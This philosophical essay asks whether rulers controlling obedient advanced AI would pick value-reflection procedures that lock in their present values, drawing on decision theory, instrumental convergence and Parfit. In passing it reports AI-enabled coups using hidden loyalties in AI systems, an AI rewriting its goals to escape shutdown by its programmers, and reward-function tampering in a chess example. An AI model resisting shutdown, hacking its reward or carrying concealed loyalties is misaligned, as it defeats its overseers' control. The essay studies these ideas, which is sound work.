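# Would rulers choose ways of reflecting that protect the values they already hold?

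## What does it mean for a ruler to choose how to reflect?

A reflection procedure is a set of rules for how a person or group reconsiders its values. The rules set out who advises, what may be questioned, and who accepts the result. Most people never choose such rules, and their values change as they read, argue and grow older. Some writers on the long-term future think that advanced artificial intelligence could let people choose the rules deliberately, and that a very few people might choose them for everyone else.

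In the scenario considered here, one person or a small group controls AI systems that outperform human experts and obey orders, and nobody can remove these rulers from power. The rulers can ask the AI what they would value after thinking for far longer than a human lifetime. They can then have the AI put the answer into effect and keep it there indefinitely.

Past rulers depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could end that dependence. A head of state could replace soldiers with machines loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the military later deploys. Or a few executives and officials could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover. Once in power,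 the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI. The report does not estimate how many people would try to seize power in these ways.

AI with the necessary ability may be close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written in November for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also expect AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of AI reaching that second level in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. These forecasts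 cover only ability. A ruler would also need the AI to obey, and Lifland's group thinks companies are not on track to ensure that. If they fail, the AI may end up choosing the future, and the ruler's preferences about reflection will matter much less.

### Why the procedure comes before the answer

An AI can't calculate a single answer to the question "What would I value after long thought?" unless someone specifies what kind of thought to simulate. This includes whether the ruler thinks alone or argues with critics, which books the ruler reads first, and which conviction gives way when two conflict.

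William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), call settings like these "free parameters". Their list includes how to resolve contradictions among one's preferences (if one cares about consistency at all), how much weight to give intuitions relative to simplicity and explanatory power, which arguments count as persuasive, and how far reflection may move from its starting point. They expect future people to have enough thinking power for each person to run billions of reflections, each simulating millions of years of thought from a different starting point or by a different method. A ruler could draw on all of these, but if the simulated selves disagreed, someone would still have to decide which to follow or how to combine their views.

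The ruler could also ask the AI to choose the best procedure, but the AI would then need a standard for "best". If it uses the ruler's present values, those values determine which procedure is chosen. If it uses whatever values the ruler ends up with, almost any procedure can pass, since a person whom some process has turned into a believer, or an atheist, will usually think the process worked well. A capable AI might also forecast where each procedure leads and let the ruler pick an outcome, which would suit a ruler who is nervous about reflecting. But this is still a procedure, and it protects the ruler's present values a good deal, because the ruler uses them to judge every outcome.

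How much the choice of procedure changes the answer depends partly on what morality is. If moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, as moral realists believe, then different careful procedures might arrive at the same facts. Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason to expect different procedures to end up in the same place if anti-realism is right. They compare this to people walking from the same spot, who are still close together after ten metres whichever way they went, but far apart after a hundred miles even if their directions differed only slightly.

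Even if moral realism is true and there are moral facts to find, a ruler's choice of how to reflect still matters, because a procedure that forbids certain questions can miss those facts.

### Four procedures for one ruler

Suppose a ruler believes the teachings of her national religion and wants her country to keep practising it. She pays for church schools and keeps unbelievers out of high office. The country's faith is a final goal, which she wants for its own sake. The schools are an instrumental goal, which she wants only as a means to something else. If the AI showed her that church schools drive teenagers out of the church, she could close them without changing her final goals. The rule about unbelievers could be either kind of goal. Perhaps she fears that they would undermine the church, or thinks it wrong in itself for them to govern the faithful. She may never have asked herself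 which.

With open reflection, she lets the AI question any value, and she acts on the outcome. The AI may ask whether the religion is true, whether a state should promote it, and whether she should be ruling at all. If her simulated selves conclude that the state should cut its ties with the church, she cuts them. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, defends something close to this for AI systems rather than human rulers. It argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values shift as they reflect, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested.

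Screened reflection also lets values change, but each change must pass a test that she set beforehand. She might require that a panel of present-day clergy hear the whole argument and accept it, or that she herself accept it after a month's study. How far her values can change depends mostly on how strict the test is. If almost any sound argument would pass, she has something close to open reflection, but if only conclusions friendly to the church would pass, the screening is a formality that keeps the faith safe.

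Under protected reflection, a ruler fixes certain values in advance and lets only facts, means and details change. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe people who would act on reflection only if it could not lead them away from some preferred starting belief, such as a specific religious view. They compare such people to politicians who pick advisers with a similar worldview and ask them how to carry it out. A ruler could learn a lot this way. An AI might persuade her that her scripture demands far more charity than the state gives, or work out what the faith implies about minds that run on computers. She might end up governing very differently while her country remained devoted to the same religion.

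The ruler's last option is not to reflect. She treats the AI as staff, asking it how to get what she wants but never what to want. She can have reasons for this other than stubbornness. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone buying a partner's birthday present who strongly suspects that countless years of ethical thought would change their view of how to spend the money. Most people in that position would still buy the present.

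| Question | Open | Screened | Protected | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do church schools keep young people in the faith? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as practical advice |
| What does the faith imply about minds that run on computers? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, her present opinion stands |
| Should unbelievers hold high office? | Yes | Yes, but a change must pass the test | Only if she has not fixed the rule in advance | No |
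| Should the country keep the religion at all? | Yes | Yes, but a change must pass the test | No | No |

The boundaries of protected reflection can be hard to draw for a religious ruler. Protected reflection lets factual beliefs change, and most believers would say that the truth of their religion is a matter of fact. Suppose the AI found strong evidence that someone had forged the founding scripture centuries after its supposed date. A ruler who values the religion because she thinks it true would lose her reason for valuing it. To protect the value, she would have to protect the belief too, by stopping the AI from following certain evidence. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes a more drastic version, in which a zealot uses future technology to become so certain that a favoured religion is true that no new evidence could ever rationally change that belief.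 A ruler whose final goal was national unity, with the church as its emblem, would have less reason to block evidence about the scripture.

### Value drift and value lock-in

Value drift is a change in someone's values that their present self would not endorse. If the ruler gradually grows bored with church services and forty years from now lets the church decay, that is drift by her present standards. If she instead loses her faith through an inquiry that she set up and promised to abide by, it is less clear whether that is drift, because her younger self would have hated the result but accepted the process. What a ruler counts as drift therefore depends partly on which procedure she is willing to trust.

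A ruler's values can drift even if she is neither bored nor weak-willed. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), point out that humans seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, rather than keeping their goals separate. Learning something new can therefore change what a person wants as well as what she knows. They think the same might be true of the AI systems that act on a ruler's behalf, but that an institution could probably eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

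A ruler who succeeded in this could bring about value lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that global value lock-in happens at a certain time if two things are true. Before that time, powerful actors might have ended up with many different values. After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of those possibilities, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside the subset. They mean unlikely as judged by an observer who is far better informed than anyone alive and has watched millions of civilisations like ours. The lock-in need not be eternal, as they also have in mind cases that last for at least millions of years and greatly affect how good the future is.

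The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in differently in *The Precipice* (2020), as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. But whether something is almost impossible to change can depend on who is trying to change it. A ruler with complete control could easily abolish the state religion, but her subjects could not, and an AI that she had built to dislike the idea might be able to abolish it but never choose to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid this difficulty by asking how probable a change is, rather than who could make it. If the ruler will almost certainly keep the religion, and no other powerful actor is likely to adopt different values, their definition applies even though she could repeal the law tomorrow. MacAskill's Forethought essay treats rulers who could change course but will not as among the central cases that the term should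 cover.

An acknowledged weakness of the definition is that it does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that has reflected at length and would still listen to a new argument. So open reflection can also end in lock-in. A ruler who questioned everything and came back to her faith might be as unlikely to leave it as one who forbade questioning it. An observer would have to look at how each ruler reached her position to tell them apart.

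Lock-in can also come well before the AI has finished thinking. Once the ruler adopts a protected procedure that nobody will overturn, the range of likely values has already narrowed, even if the AI then spends centuries on the details. MacAskill's list of values that could persist includes those that contain a method for their own revision. Lock-in can happen gradually, too. A group unsure of its values could first make society stable in other ways, then grow surer over hundreds of years until a large change of mind is very unlikely.

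The word "global" also matters. A ruler who controls one country might fix its religion, but Davidson and colleagues note that outsiders could prevent this from lasting unless treaties of non-interference were also locked in.

### A rational ruler and an actual one

There are two questions about whether rulers would choose ways of reflecting that protect their current values. The first is what a rational ruler would choose, meaning one who has accurate beliefs and picks the procedure that best serves their final goals. Argument can largely settle this question. The main argument for protection is that a ruler whose goals changed would stop working towards their present ones. The second question is what actual rulers are likely to choose, which requires evidence about how powerful people think, what constrains them, and what they have done before.

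The way of reflecting that a ruler has reason to choose could differ from the one she would actually choose. The religious ruler might have good reason to shield her faith, yet order an open inquiry because she is confident it will vindicate her. Or she might have excellent reasons to let the AI test her beliefs, but refuse because she dislikes contradiction. MacAskill observes that a dictator faces no social pressure to justify moral views and never has to encounter an opposing one. Many rulers might not consider how to reflect at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe people today as mostly having things they like, including their own power, and wanting more of them.

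Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue mainly that lasting lock-in would be feasible, and say much less about how likely it is. They say it is possible that almost no humans would want to build an extremely stable institution to pursue a goal they could not later change.

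## Why would any agent want to keep its present goals?

The main reason to expect rulers to want such an institution comes from work on machines. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that better meet the agent's goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he called the aim goal-content integrity. Goal preservation is a plainer name for it. The argument does not depend on the agent being a machine.

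Suppose a ruler wants her country to keep its religion. Whether it does depends partly on what she does in ten or fifty years, which will depend on what she wants then. She will go on funding and defending the church if she still wants a religious country, but not if she has stopped caring. The country is therefore more likely to stay religious if she goes on wanting it to, and this gives her a reason now to prevent her wants from changing.

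She only needs to want something that her later self could help bring about, even if she doesn't think the goal is noble or enjoy having it. The same reasoning would apply to a ruler who wanted gold or, in the stock example, an AI that wanted paperclips. That is why Bostrom lists goal preservation, along with survival and acquiring resources, under instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means.

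Bostrom adds that the argument applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will constantly change its subgoals as it learns. He also objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge like those people feel. Most people, he points out, have good reason to fill out a tax return but no drive to do it. A ruler could likewise have a reason to protect her goals without feeling anxious about losing them.

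Bostrom thinks that, for some agents, the reason to keep their present goals is more basic than the reason to survive. Software that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops running, as long as another copy with the same goals keeps running. A human ruler could also rely on a substitute. If an AI with her present goals would run the country whatever she later came to think, and she could not order it to stop, changing her mind would do very little harm to those goals.

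### Scoring the future by present goals

The argument can be written as a rule for choosing. Let m be a change that the agent could make to itself, with "no change" as one of the options, and let U_now be the utility function it has at the moment of choosing. The agent picks the m that maximises

E[U_now(outcome given m)]

where E stands for expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, explain why the subscript says "now". An AI that makes paperclips and is wondering whether to make thumbtacks instead needs some standard for comparing the two goals. It hasn't switched yet, so the standard it has is the number of paperclips, and by that standard the old goal will probably win.

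Suppose the ruler thinks her country has a 90 percent chance of staying religious for a thousand years if she keeps wanting it to, and still a 20 percent chance if she stops, because the church has other defenders. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, keeping the goal has an expected value of 0.9 and dropping it has an expected value of 0.2. If she would certainly drop the goal without protection, then protection is worth 0.7 to her, and she should accept any loss smaller than that to get it.

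She would rarely be so certain. If p is the chance that she would lose the goal without protection, then perfect protection raises the church's chance of success by 0.7 times p, which is only 7 percentage points when p is 10 percent. Suppose that protecting her faith means sending away clever but sceptical advisers, and that losing their help cuts the church's chances from 90 percent to 75. If p is 10 percent, she does better to keep the advisers and take the risk, which gives the church an 83 percent chance. Sending them away is better only when p is above about 21 percent. An agent can therefore have a real reason to keep its goals but not enough reason to protect them.

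The result also depends on which goals the agent uses to judge outcomes. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared three kinds of agent, which they called realistic, hedonistic and ignorant. The table applies their distinction to the ruler, who can keep her goal or swap it for one that any outcome would satisfy.

| Agent | How it judges a change | Keep | Swap | Choice |
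|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing that its later self will act on the new one | 0.9 | 0.2 | Keeps |
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have later | 0.9 | 1.0 | Swaps |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, without foreseeing that its later self will act differently | 0.9 | 0.9 | Either |

In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent acts on the world at each step and can also choose any utility function for its next step without penalty. Their running example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that rewrites its utility function to return the maximum score whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic agent types the command. A realistic agent doesn't, because it foresees that its later self would then play worse chess. An ignorant agent has no preference, so it might damage itself by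 accident.

Everitt and colleagues define a realistic agent as one that maximises its original utility and correctly predicts its own conduct. They proved that such an agent makes only harmless changes to itself. It might rewrite its code to run faster, but each later version will choose as well, judged by the original goal, as the first version would have. They concede that this is nearly a tautology, given the definition. The proof is most useful for showing how much the conclusion depends on the agent's foresight and on its judging by its original utility. Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent which changes itself only for a strict improvement by its present utility function will not change that function. The newer proof also covers agents that settle ties at random. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak showed in *Performance of Bounded-Rational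 Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) that the guarantee fails for agents whose rationality is limited, which would include every human ruler.

A ruler who approves of any process of reflection that leaves her later self satisfied is hedonistic in this sense. Miller and colleagues would probably say that she is not a counterexample to Bostrom, because observers had misread her goal. They discuss an AI that tampers with an internal meter of its success, and conclude that it wanted a high reading all along. Similarly, a ruler who would swap her religion for easy contentment presumably wanted contentment more than the religion.

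Everitt and colleagues note that if a designer builds a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. This problem disappears if the agent's goal already specifies how to act on what it learns. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. It can settle the conjecture and change all its plans without changing its utility function. A ruler who wanted what is good, whatever that is, might be in the same position, and reflection would then be a way of pursuing her goal.

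### When a rational agent would change its goals

Omohundro and Bostrom both accept that some agents would rewrite their own goals. In every case they describe, the change serves the agent's existing goals better than keeping them would, so the formula still holds but favors change.

An agent may have goals about its own goals. Bostrom's example is someone who wants to become a person motivated by compassion. He also discusses people who decide to have a child. They may not care much for children, yet predict that they will come to love this one for its own sake. Perhaps they want to become people who care about someone in that way, or perhaps they want to be parents and the new love comes with the role. Goals about goals can also favor keeping present values, as when a ruler strongly wants to die in the faith of her childhood. Bostrom also thinks some people might change a few of their goals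 to reduce conflicts among them.

Another exception arises when part of a utility function takes up a lot of memory and will hardly ever affect a decision. The agent may then do better to delete that part. This would matter little to a ruler with enormous computing power.

The remaining exceptions involve other agents. If others can see what an agent wants, its goals affect how they treat it. Omohundro suggests that an agent might add a desire for revenge, even costly revenge, and reveal it to deter attacks. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt keeping its word as a final goal, so that partners will trust it with a deal. Others may also care about the agent's goals in themselves. For example, a neighbouring state might offer an alliance only to a ruler who sincerely shared its faith.

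Everitt and colleagues' proof about realistic agents excludes all of these cases by assuming that neither an agent's utility nor the world's response depends on which changes the agent makes to itself. If an agent has no preferences about its own goals and nobody else reacts to them, it has little left to gain from changing them.

Miller and colleagues work out the case with onlookers in most detail. Suppose an AI wants Alice to be nice to it and promises her a reward if she is. Once she has been nice, the AI has no further reason to give her the reward. Alice can foresee this, so she is mean, and the AI ends up worse off than if it could have bound itself to its promise. Threatening to punish her also fails, because once she has been mean, carrying out the threat would only waste resources. If the AI could visibly rewrite its utility function so that it hated breaking its word, Alice would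 believe it. A good reputation can sometimes make its promises believable too, but the short-term gain from cheating may be too large, and an agent that can rewrite itself has less to lose from a bad reputation because it can always regain trust with another rewrite.

Their paper opens with a story about an AI that cares only about paperclips and is still weaker than its programmers. The AI expects the programmers to switch it off, and they would not believe it if it promised to look after them. So it rewrites itself to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want. If it has a 5 percent chance of getting to make its paperclips with the old goal and a 40 percent chance with the new one, then under the formula it should make the change. Later the AI becomes strong enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It searches itself for hidden code that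 might switch its old goals back on, because the argument for goal preservation now applies to its new goals.

According to Miller and colleagues, an agent will usually want to change its goals only if it expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. How much it changes depends on the other agents around it. It would probably make some modifications if it had a few strong rivals. If it were one of many equals competing at the edge of survival, it might replace nearly all its original goals with ones that help it survive. An AI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would probably change nothing.

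A ruler whom nobody can remove is closest to that last case. She needs other people's trust much less than she did while she was gaining power, when she may have needed generals, investors or foreign governments. Even then, she would have had to rely more on oaths and hostages than on real changes in what she wanted, because people can't rewrite their desires at will or open them to inspection. But if she did come to care about her allies while she needed them, the argument gives her a reason to keep caring once she no longer needs them.

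### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025, *Philosophical Studies*) argues that an agent can drop a goal without being instrumentally irrational. The paper distinguishes means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom can appeal only to means-rationality, because their argument for goal preservation has to work for agents with almost any final goal, however pointless.

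1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals that it has.
2. While the agent still has a goal, it has not yet failed to achieve it.
3. After dropping the goal, the agent does nothing more to achieve it, but it is no longer the agent's goal.
4. So at no time does the agent, by dropping a goal, fail to take a required means to a goal that it has.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day, she no longer cares that the wall is half finished. It is hard to say when she made a mistake, because she spent the first day painting and had no goal to fail at on the second.

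Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually a rational choice. They deny only that dropping it is irrational, and they do not claim that agents will drop their goals. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests, though it matters for predicting what a perfectly rational agent must do.

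An obvious reply is that Marian made her mistake on the first day, when she chose not to press the button even though she wanted a blue wall and knew the wall would not be blue unless she pressed it. On this view, someone who plans to paint tomorrow but throws away the paint tonight is already being irrational tonight. Southan and colleagues think the cases differ because the person who threw away the paint will still want to paint tomorrow and have no way to do it, while Marian will no longer want the wall painted by the time it goes unpainted.

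This defence seems to prove too much. Suppose a dying woman wants her school to stay open after her death and can ensure this by signing a deed. If she doesn't bother to sign, she will never both want the school open and find it closed, because she will be dead. Yet not signing looks like a plain failure to take the means to her end. If she is irrational, then an agent can fail a goal today even if nobody will still have that goal when the results arrive, and the same could be true of Marian. Southan and colleagues could answer that the deed is an ordinary means, whereas Marian's button protects the goal itself. They would then need to explain why that difference matters, because their reason for treating the goal as special applies equally to the dead.

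The two sides seem to mean different things by "goal". On one view, a goal is a preference about the whole future. An agent that prefers futures with a blue wall counts an unpainted wall as a loss, even in a future where it has stopped caring about the wall. It will press the button for the same reason that it buys the paint. The formula describes this kind of agent. The objection fits better with goals that matter to an agent only while it has them. A man who wants a large dinner loses nothing if his hunger passes before he eats, even if he takes a pill to remove it.

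Rulers have goals of both kinds. The religious ruler may love hunting because she enjoys it. If the AI offers to replace that love with a love of music, she may not mind, since she would enjoy the music as much. But her wish that her grandchildren's grandchildren should worship as she does concerns what happens after her death, and it would make little sense for her to want this only while she still wanted it. Political and religious aims, which are the most likely to shape a country for a very long time, mostly seem to be of this second kind.

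A human ruler can also have reasons to keep her values that Omohundro and Bostrom's general argument cannot rely on. She probably thinks that her faith is true and that abandoning it would be wrong. Similarly, believing that murder is wrong gives someone a reason not to become a murderer. The objection doesn't apply to such reasons, because they concern ends. But they do depend on the ruler's confidence that her values are correct, which she could lose if she came to suspect a mistake in them.

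### What if we knew nothing about an agent's desires?

Bostrom's thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to act on reasons to keep their goals, not just that some agents have such reasons. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this with decision theory by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. Gallow assigns each way the world could turn out a random number for how well it satisfies her. Each number is drawn independently, has the same average, and is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below that average. Gallow then gives Sia a decision and asks how likely her desires are to favour each option.

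In a one-off choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. Keeping one's desires does better than even because it comes before a further choice. Suppose Sia can keep her desires or change them, and will then choose between two prizes, A and B. If she changes them, she will pick A. Assume for now that she cares only about the prize. Under half of all possible desires she prefers A, so changing makes no difference to her. Under the other half she prefers B and does better to keep her desires, so changing is never the better option.

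Sia might also care about the change itself. She then compares changing her desires and getting A with the better of two other outcomes, keeping her desires and getting A or keeping them and getting B. If the values she assigns to the three outcomes all come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so she will keep her desires two times in three. With ten prizes instead of two, she would keep them ten times in eleven. Keeping her present desires lets her choose well, by her present standards, from whatever prizes turn up.

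Gallow expects this to hold in many other decisions, but not all. Suppose Sia wants only to press the left button as often as possible, and each press makes her want only to press the right one. She can't pursue her goal without losing it. Something similar could happen to a ruler who most wanted to understand her religion as fully as anyone could, if the study required was likely to end her belief.

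Gallow also found that random desires tend to favour acts that leave less to chance, which counts against open reflection if the ruler can't tell where it will lead. But they also tend to favour acts that leave more choices for later, which counts against fixing any value permanently while there is still time to wait.

These results are weaker than they may sound, because Gallow doesn't estimate how often an agent would face each sort of decision. Gallow also distinguishes between what is useful to have and what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because trying would mean giving up too much and would probably fail. Protecting one's values could likewise be useful but not worth pursuing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related point about survival, that a means to one of an agent's final goals may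 not serve those goals taken together. A ruler who wants the country to be both faithful and peaceful might find that guarding the faith meant persecuting dissenters and starting a civil war.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts do not support the thesis. The example of the ruler's 90 and 20 percent used the simplest account, on which an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to come about. That account is enough to compare two options for one ruler, but not to support a claim about nearly all possible agents.

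Random desires are a poor model of a human ruler's desires, which her ministers and biographers could describe in some detail. Gallow's results are most useful for an agent about which we know nothing. For a particular ruler, we can look at her goals and ask whether protecting them would help her achieve them.

### Conditions for the argument

The objections leave standing a common reason for agents to preserve their goals. It has force when these conditions hold:

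- The goal concerns how the world goes, whether or not the agent still cares by then. The ruler's wish for a religious country qualifies, and her love of hunting probably doesn't.
- The agent judges the future by its present goals, and can foresee how a change in them would alter what it does.
- Its later conduct makes a difference. If the church would flourish equally well under an indifferent ruler, she has little to protect.
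- Nothing it already wants calls for the change. It has no wish to become a different sort of agent, and nobody whose help it needs would reward it for becoming one.
- Protection costs less than it is worth, after allowing for the chance that the goal would have survived anyway and for the agent's other goals.

An unremovable ruler with plans for the distant future could meet most of these conditions. The one a human is least certain to meet is foresight. Bostrom writes that people often seem happy to let their values drift, and suggests they may do so because they don't know exactly what their values are.

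Whether rationality also requires an agent to keep its goals is still disputed. Southan and colleagues argue that it doesn't, and their case is stronger than their opponents' for goals that matter only while someone has them, but weaker for goals about the whole future. If they are right about both, a ruler could either let her faith lapse or protect it without making a mistake in reasoning, and she would still have the ordinary reason to protect it.

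## Do people with power fear changes in their own values?

A person with that kind of foresight might act like the nineteenth-century Russian nobleman whom the philosopher Derek Parfit described in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). The nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

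The young man is acting in line with the argument for goal preservation. He wants the peasants to have the land even if he no longer cares by then, and he can see that he would keep it if his wishes changed as he got older.

In middle age the nobleman does lose his ideals. He asks his wife to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from her promise. Parfit thinks most people believe that someone who has received a promise can always waive it, unless something clouds his judgment. A smoker who has asked a friend never to give him cigarettes doesn't release the friend by begging for one, because addiction clouds his judgment. But the nobleman is sane and sober. If his wife is still bound, it must be because he is in some sense not the man she made the promise to.

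Parfit offers such a sense. He explores the view that being the same person over time consists in psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits, which can be stronger or weaker. He compares people to nations. Historians can treat England as one nation throughout or divide its history into Anglo-Saxon and medieval England, and no deeper fact makes either description the true one. The wife may likewise see two successive selves in her husband's life and think that she owes her loyalty to the young one, who no longer exists and so can't release her. Parfit adds that his view of identity makes her attitude more plausible but doesn't prove her right.

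Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the same view undermines the nobleman's plan. If promises attach to selves, and nobody can bind someone else by a promise, then the young man can't commit his middle-aged self to giving up an inheritance. His wife will also have changed over some twenty years, so her younger self's promise may no longer bind her. And if losing his ideals amounts to death, she is now his widow. Beck also argues that a man who stops being a socialist keeps many of his memories, traits and projects. His wife made her promise to all of him, so he should keep some power to release her from it.

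These objections count against Parfit's account of what the wife owes, but they hardly affect the young man's motive, since he may want to bind his older self even if he has no right to. A ruler could also avoid some of the difficulty by relying on an AI, which might not change in twenty years as a wife would. Beck's first objection would still apply, because the ruler would be making a decision that arguably belongs to her older self.

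Korsgaard gives a different reply to Parfit in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*. She argues that even if no deep fact makes someone the same person over time, people have practical reasons to regard themselves as the same rational agent as whoever will occupy their body in the future. A ruler who agreed could see her later opinions as her own conclusions, and might fear them less than the nobleman feared his. However, Anomaly (2008) argues in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* that Kantian replies of this kind fail.

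Parfit's view also makes it easier to be harsh to one's later self. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argues that people can rationally care less about a part of their future, such as a day of pain in forty years, if they will be less psychologically connected to it. The nobleman's plan may leave him much poorer and rather bitter in middle age, but as a young man he barely regards that older man as himself.

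In that book's version of the story, the young man calls the older one his "corrupted later self". This assumes that the older man is the mistaken one. A young landowner who feared that age would turn him into a socialist could, for the same reason, sign a similar document to keep the peasants off his land.

### How people differ from the idealised agent

The nobleman is unusual because he knows what his values are, expects to lose them and minds losing them. But his values are still less definite than a utility function. "Socialist ideals" could mean that the peasants should own the land, that they should live better, or that nobody should live off an inheritance. If dividing the estates would make the peasants poorer, he would have to work out which of these he cared about most, and he might not know.

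Bostrom separates a change in someone's final goals from a change in their beliefs about what those goals are. He thinks people obviously want to be able to revise those beliefs as they discover more about themselves. But it can be hard for the person to tell which kind of change has happened. If the religious ruler stops caring whether people attend church, she may have lost a value, or she may have discovered that attendance never mattered to her except as a sign of faith. To protect her values, she would first have to state them, and if she stated them wrongly, she would be protecting something else.

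People's values are also mixed up with the rest of their thinking. An AI whose goals were stored in a separate file could keep copies of the file and go on learning without risking those goals. A person who wanted the same security might have to avoid certain books or people. For most of us, that is a lot to give up to prevent a change that may never come.

People often accept changes in their values that they can see coming. The usual example is Bostrom's, of people deciding to have a child. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* considers someone who prefers to remain childless but would prefer being a parent once they had adopted, and treats that person as a collective of at least two selves. This raises the question of how much each self's values should count, whereas the formula for goal preservation counts only the present self's values.

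Counting both the ruler's present self and her later self would not necessarily favour change. In the earlier example, keeping her goal scored 0.9, while swapping it for one that any outcome would satisfy scored 0.2 by her present goal and 1.0 by the new one. If both selves counted equally, swapping would score 0.6, so she would still keep her goal. She would swap only if her later self counted for more than seven-eighths of the total.

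Philosopher Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who go further and work to acquire values they don't yet have. Someone taking a music appreciation class may not enjoy classical music, but suspects it has a value she can't yet hear. She knows that her current values don't fully justify the effort. Callard calls her reasons for taking the class proleptic, because they anticipate a value she only partly grasps. Bostrom could reply that the student already has a goal about her own goals, which is to become a music lover. But she has only a dim idea of what that involves, so she can't easily judge the result in advance.

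A ruler who suspects that her present values are shallow might choose open reflection in the hope of becoming wiser. However, people usually aspire to change in a particular direction. A devout ruler is more likely to aspire to a deeper faith than to whatever an AI would convince her of, and protected reflection would suit the aim of deepening her faith well.

### Do people expect their values to change?

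Psychologists have studied whether ordinary people foresee such changes. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, reported six studies with more than 19,000 participants. For the study of values, they recruited 2,717 adults, aged 18 to 68, through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Participants rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism. The researchers then randomly assigned them to rate the values again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later.

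Quoidbach and colleagues compared how much people expected to change over the next decade with how much people ten years older remembered changing over the same decade of life. For example, they compared 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories. The younger group expected less change than the older group remembered. The gap was smaller among older participants but still present among those over 50. To explain it, the researchers suggest that most people think their values are admirable and so are reluctant to imagine losing them, and that people may mistake the difficulty of imagining a change for evidence that it is unlikely.

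Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that the older group's memories might be wrong. People might also expect to change without knowing in which direction. Someone who thinks she could become either more or less religious may have no better single guess than her present level. Quoidbach and colleagues had checked both possibilities for personality. Remembered change closely matched the change measured in a separate survey that had tested the same adults twice, about nine years apart, while predicted change was smaller. When the researchers asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person", predicted change was again smaller than remembered change. But they made neither check for values, as Jarrett noted.

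The researchers' term "illusion" may also be inaccurate. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* found that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted but did not expect further change in either trait. Their answers fit the average pattern in earlier research fairly well, so they may just have known how people usually develop.

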